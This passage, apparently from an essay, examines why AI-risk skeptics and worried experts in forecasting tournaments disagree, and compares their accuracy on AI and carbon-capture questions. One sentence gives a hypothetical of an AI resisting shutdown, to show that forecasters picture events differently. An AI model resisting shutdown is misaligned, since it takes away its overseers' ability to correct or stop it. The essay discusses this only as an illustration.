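One way to tell these apart would be to show participants the new evidence before telling them what their peers had concluded from it. If the peers' verdict still changed their forecasts a great deal, deference would look more likely, although someone might reasonably believe that a peer had read the evidence better. But if each group trusts mainly its own members to interpret new evidence, even for good reason, evidence that persuades one group may never have as much effect on the other. This would be true even if every member of both groups could pass an ideological Turing test.

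The groups also have different standards of evidence, with the skeptics trusting long theoretical arguments less. Neither standard is biased in itself. But a skeptic who rejects long theoretical arguments about AI catastrophe and accepts equally long ones about how AI will enrich everyone may be biased, and so may a worried researcher who does the reverse. A test for bias would look for this kind of inconsistency, but nobody in the project looked for it.

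Some behavior that looks stubborn follows from arithmetic. A person whose forecasts are consistent can't expect, on average, to change them in a particular direction. If a skeptic puts the risk at 0.1%, she can give at most a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because

10% × 1% = 0.1%

and that already uses up her whole estimate. She has to expect that most news will hardly move her, while someone at 25% has room to move a long way in both directions.

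People may also react differently to the same news because they picture different events. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an AI that resists being shut down. A worried participant may imagine it fighting off powerful governments, while a skeptic imagines a harmless case that only technically meets the definition. Each will think the other's reaction is unreasonable until one asks what the other is picturing.

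### Why understanding is separate from accuracy

Someone can state an opponent's case perfectly and still be wrong about the world. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best high school students, in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave this outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts gave it 8.6%. Both groups also forecast AI scores on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

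The Olympiad result favors the experts by a factor of 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7. Someone who thought both groups were equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress should now put about 79% on the experts. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives a factor of about 65, which is far too high because the same improvements in AI raised all the scores.

The experts had no such advantage across all 38 of the tournament's resolved questions, and they did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Expecting technology to advance quickly made the experts more accurate on AI and less accurate on carbon capture, though these were mostly different experts. Individual forecasters in both groups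 also did no better than a simple forecast of no change.

The superforecasters' date was ten years too late, but that doesn't prove they were biased, since the experts' date was also too late, by about five years. The experts' error counts against the accusation that they exaggerate what AI can do, because people who exaggerate should predict dates that are too early.

Nobody tested in 2022 whether the superforecasters could pass as worried experts. If they had passed, they could still have forecast 2035. The tournament did measure how well participants predicted each other's forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that those who did this best gave lower estimates for every kind of catastrophe. But predicting what other people think is a different skill from predicting what will happen.

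The next batch of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an early book on the dangers of superintelligence, will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has said so, that would again support the experts' view of how fast AI improves, but most of the skeptics in the 2023 project already expected very capable AI this century and doubted only that it would kill everyone.
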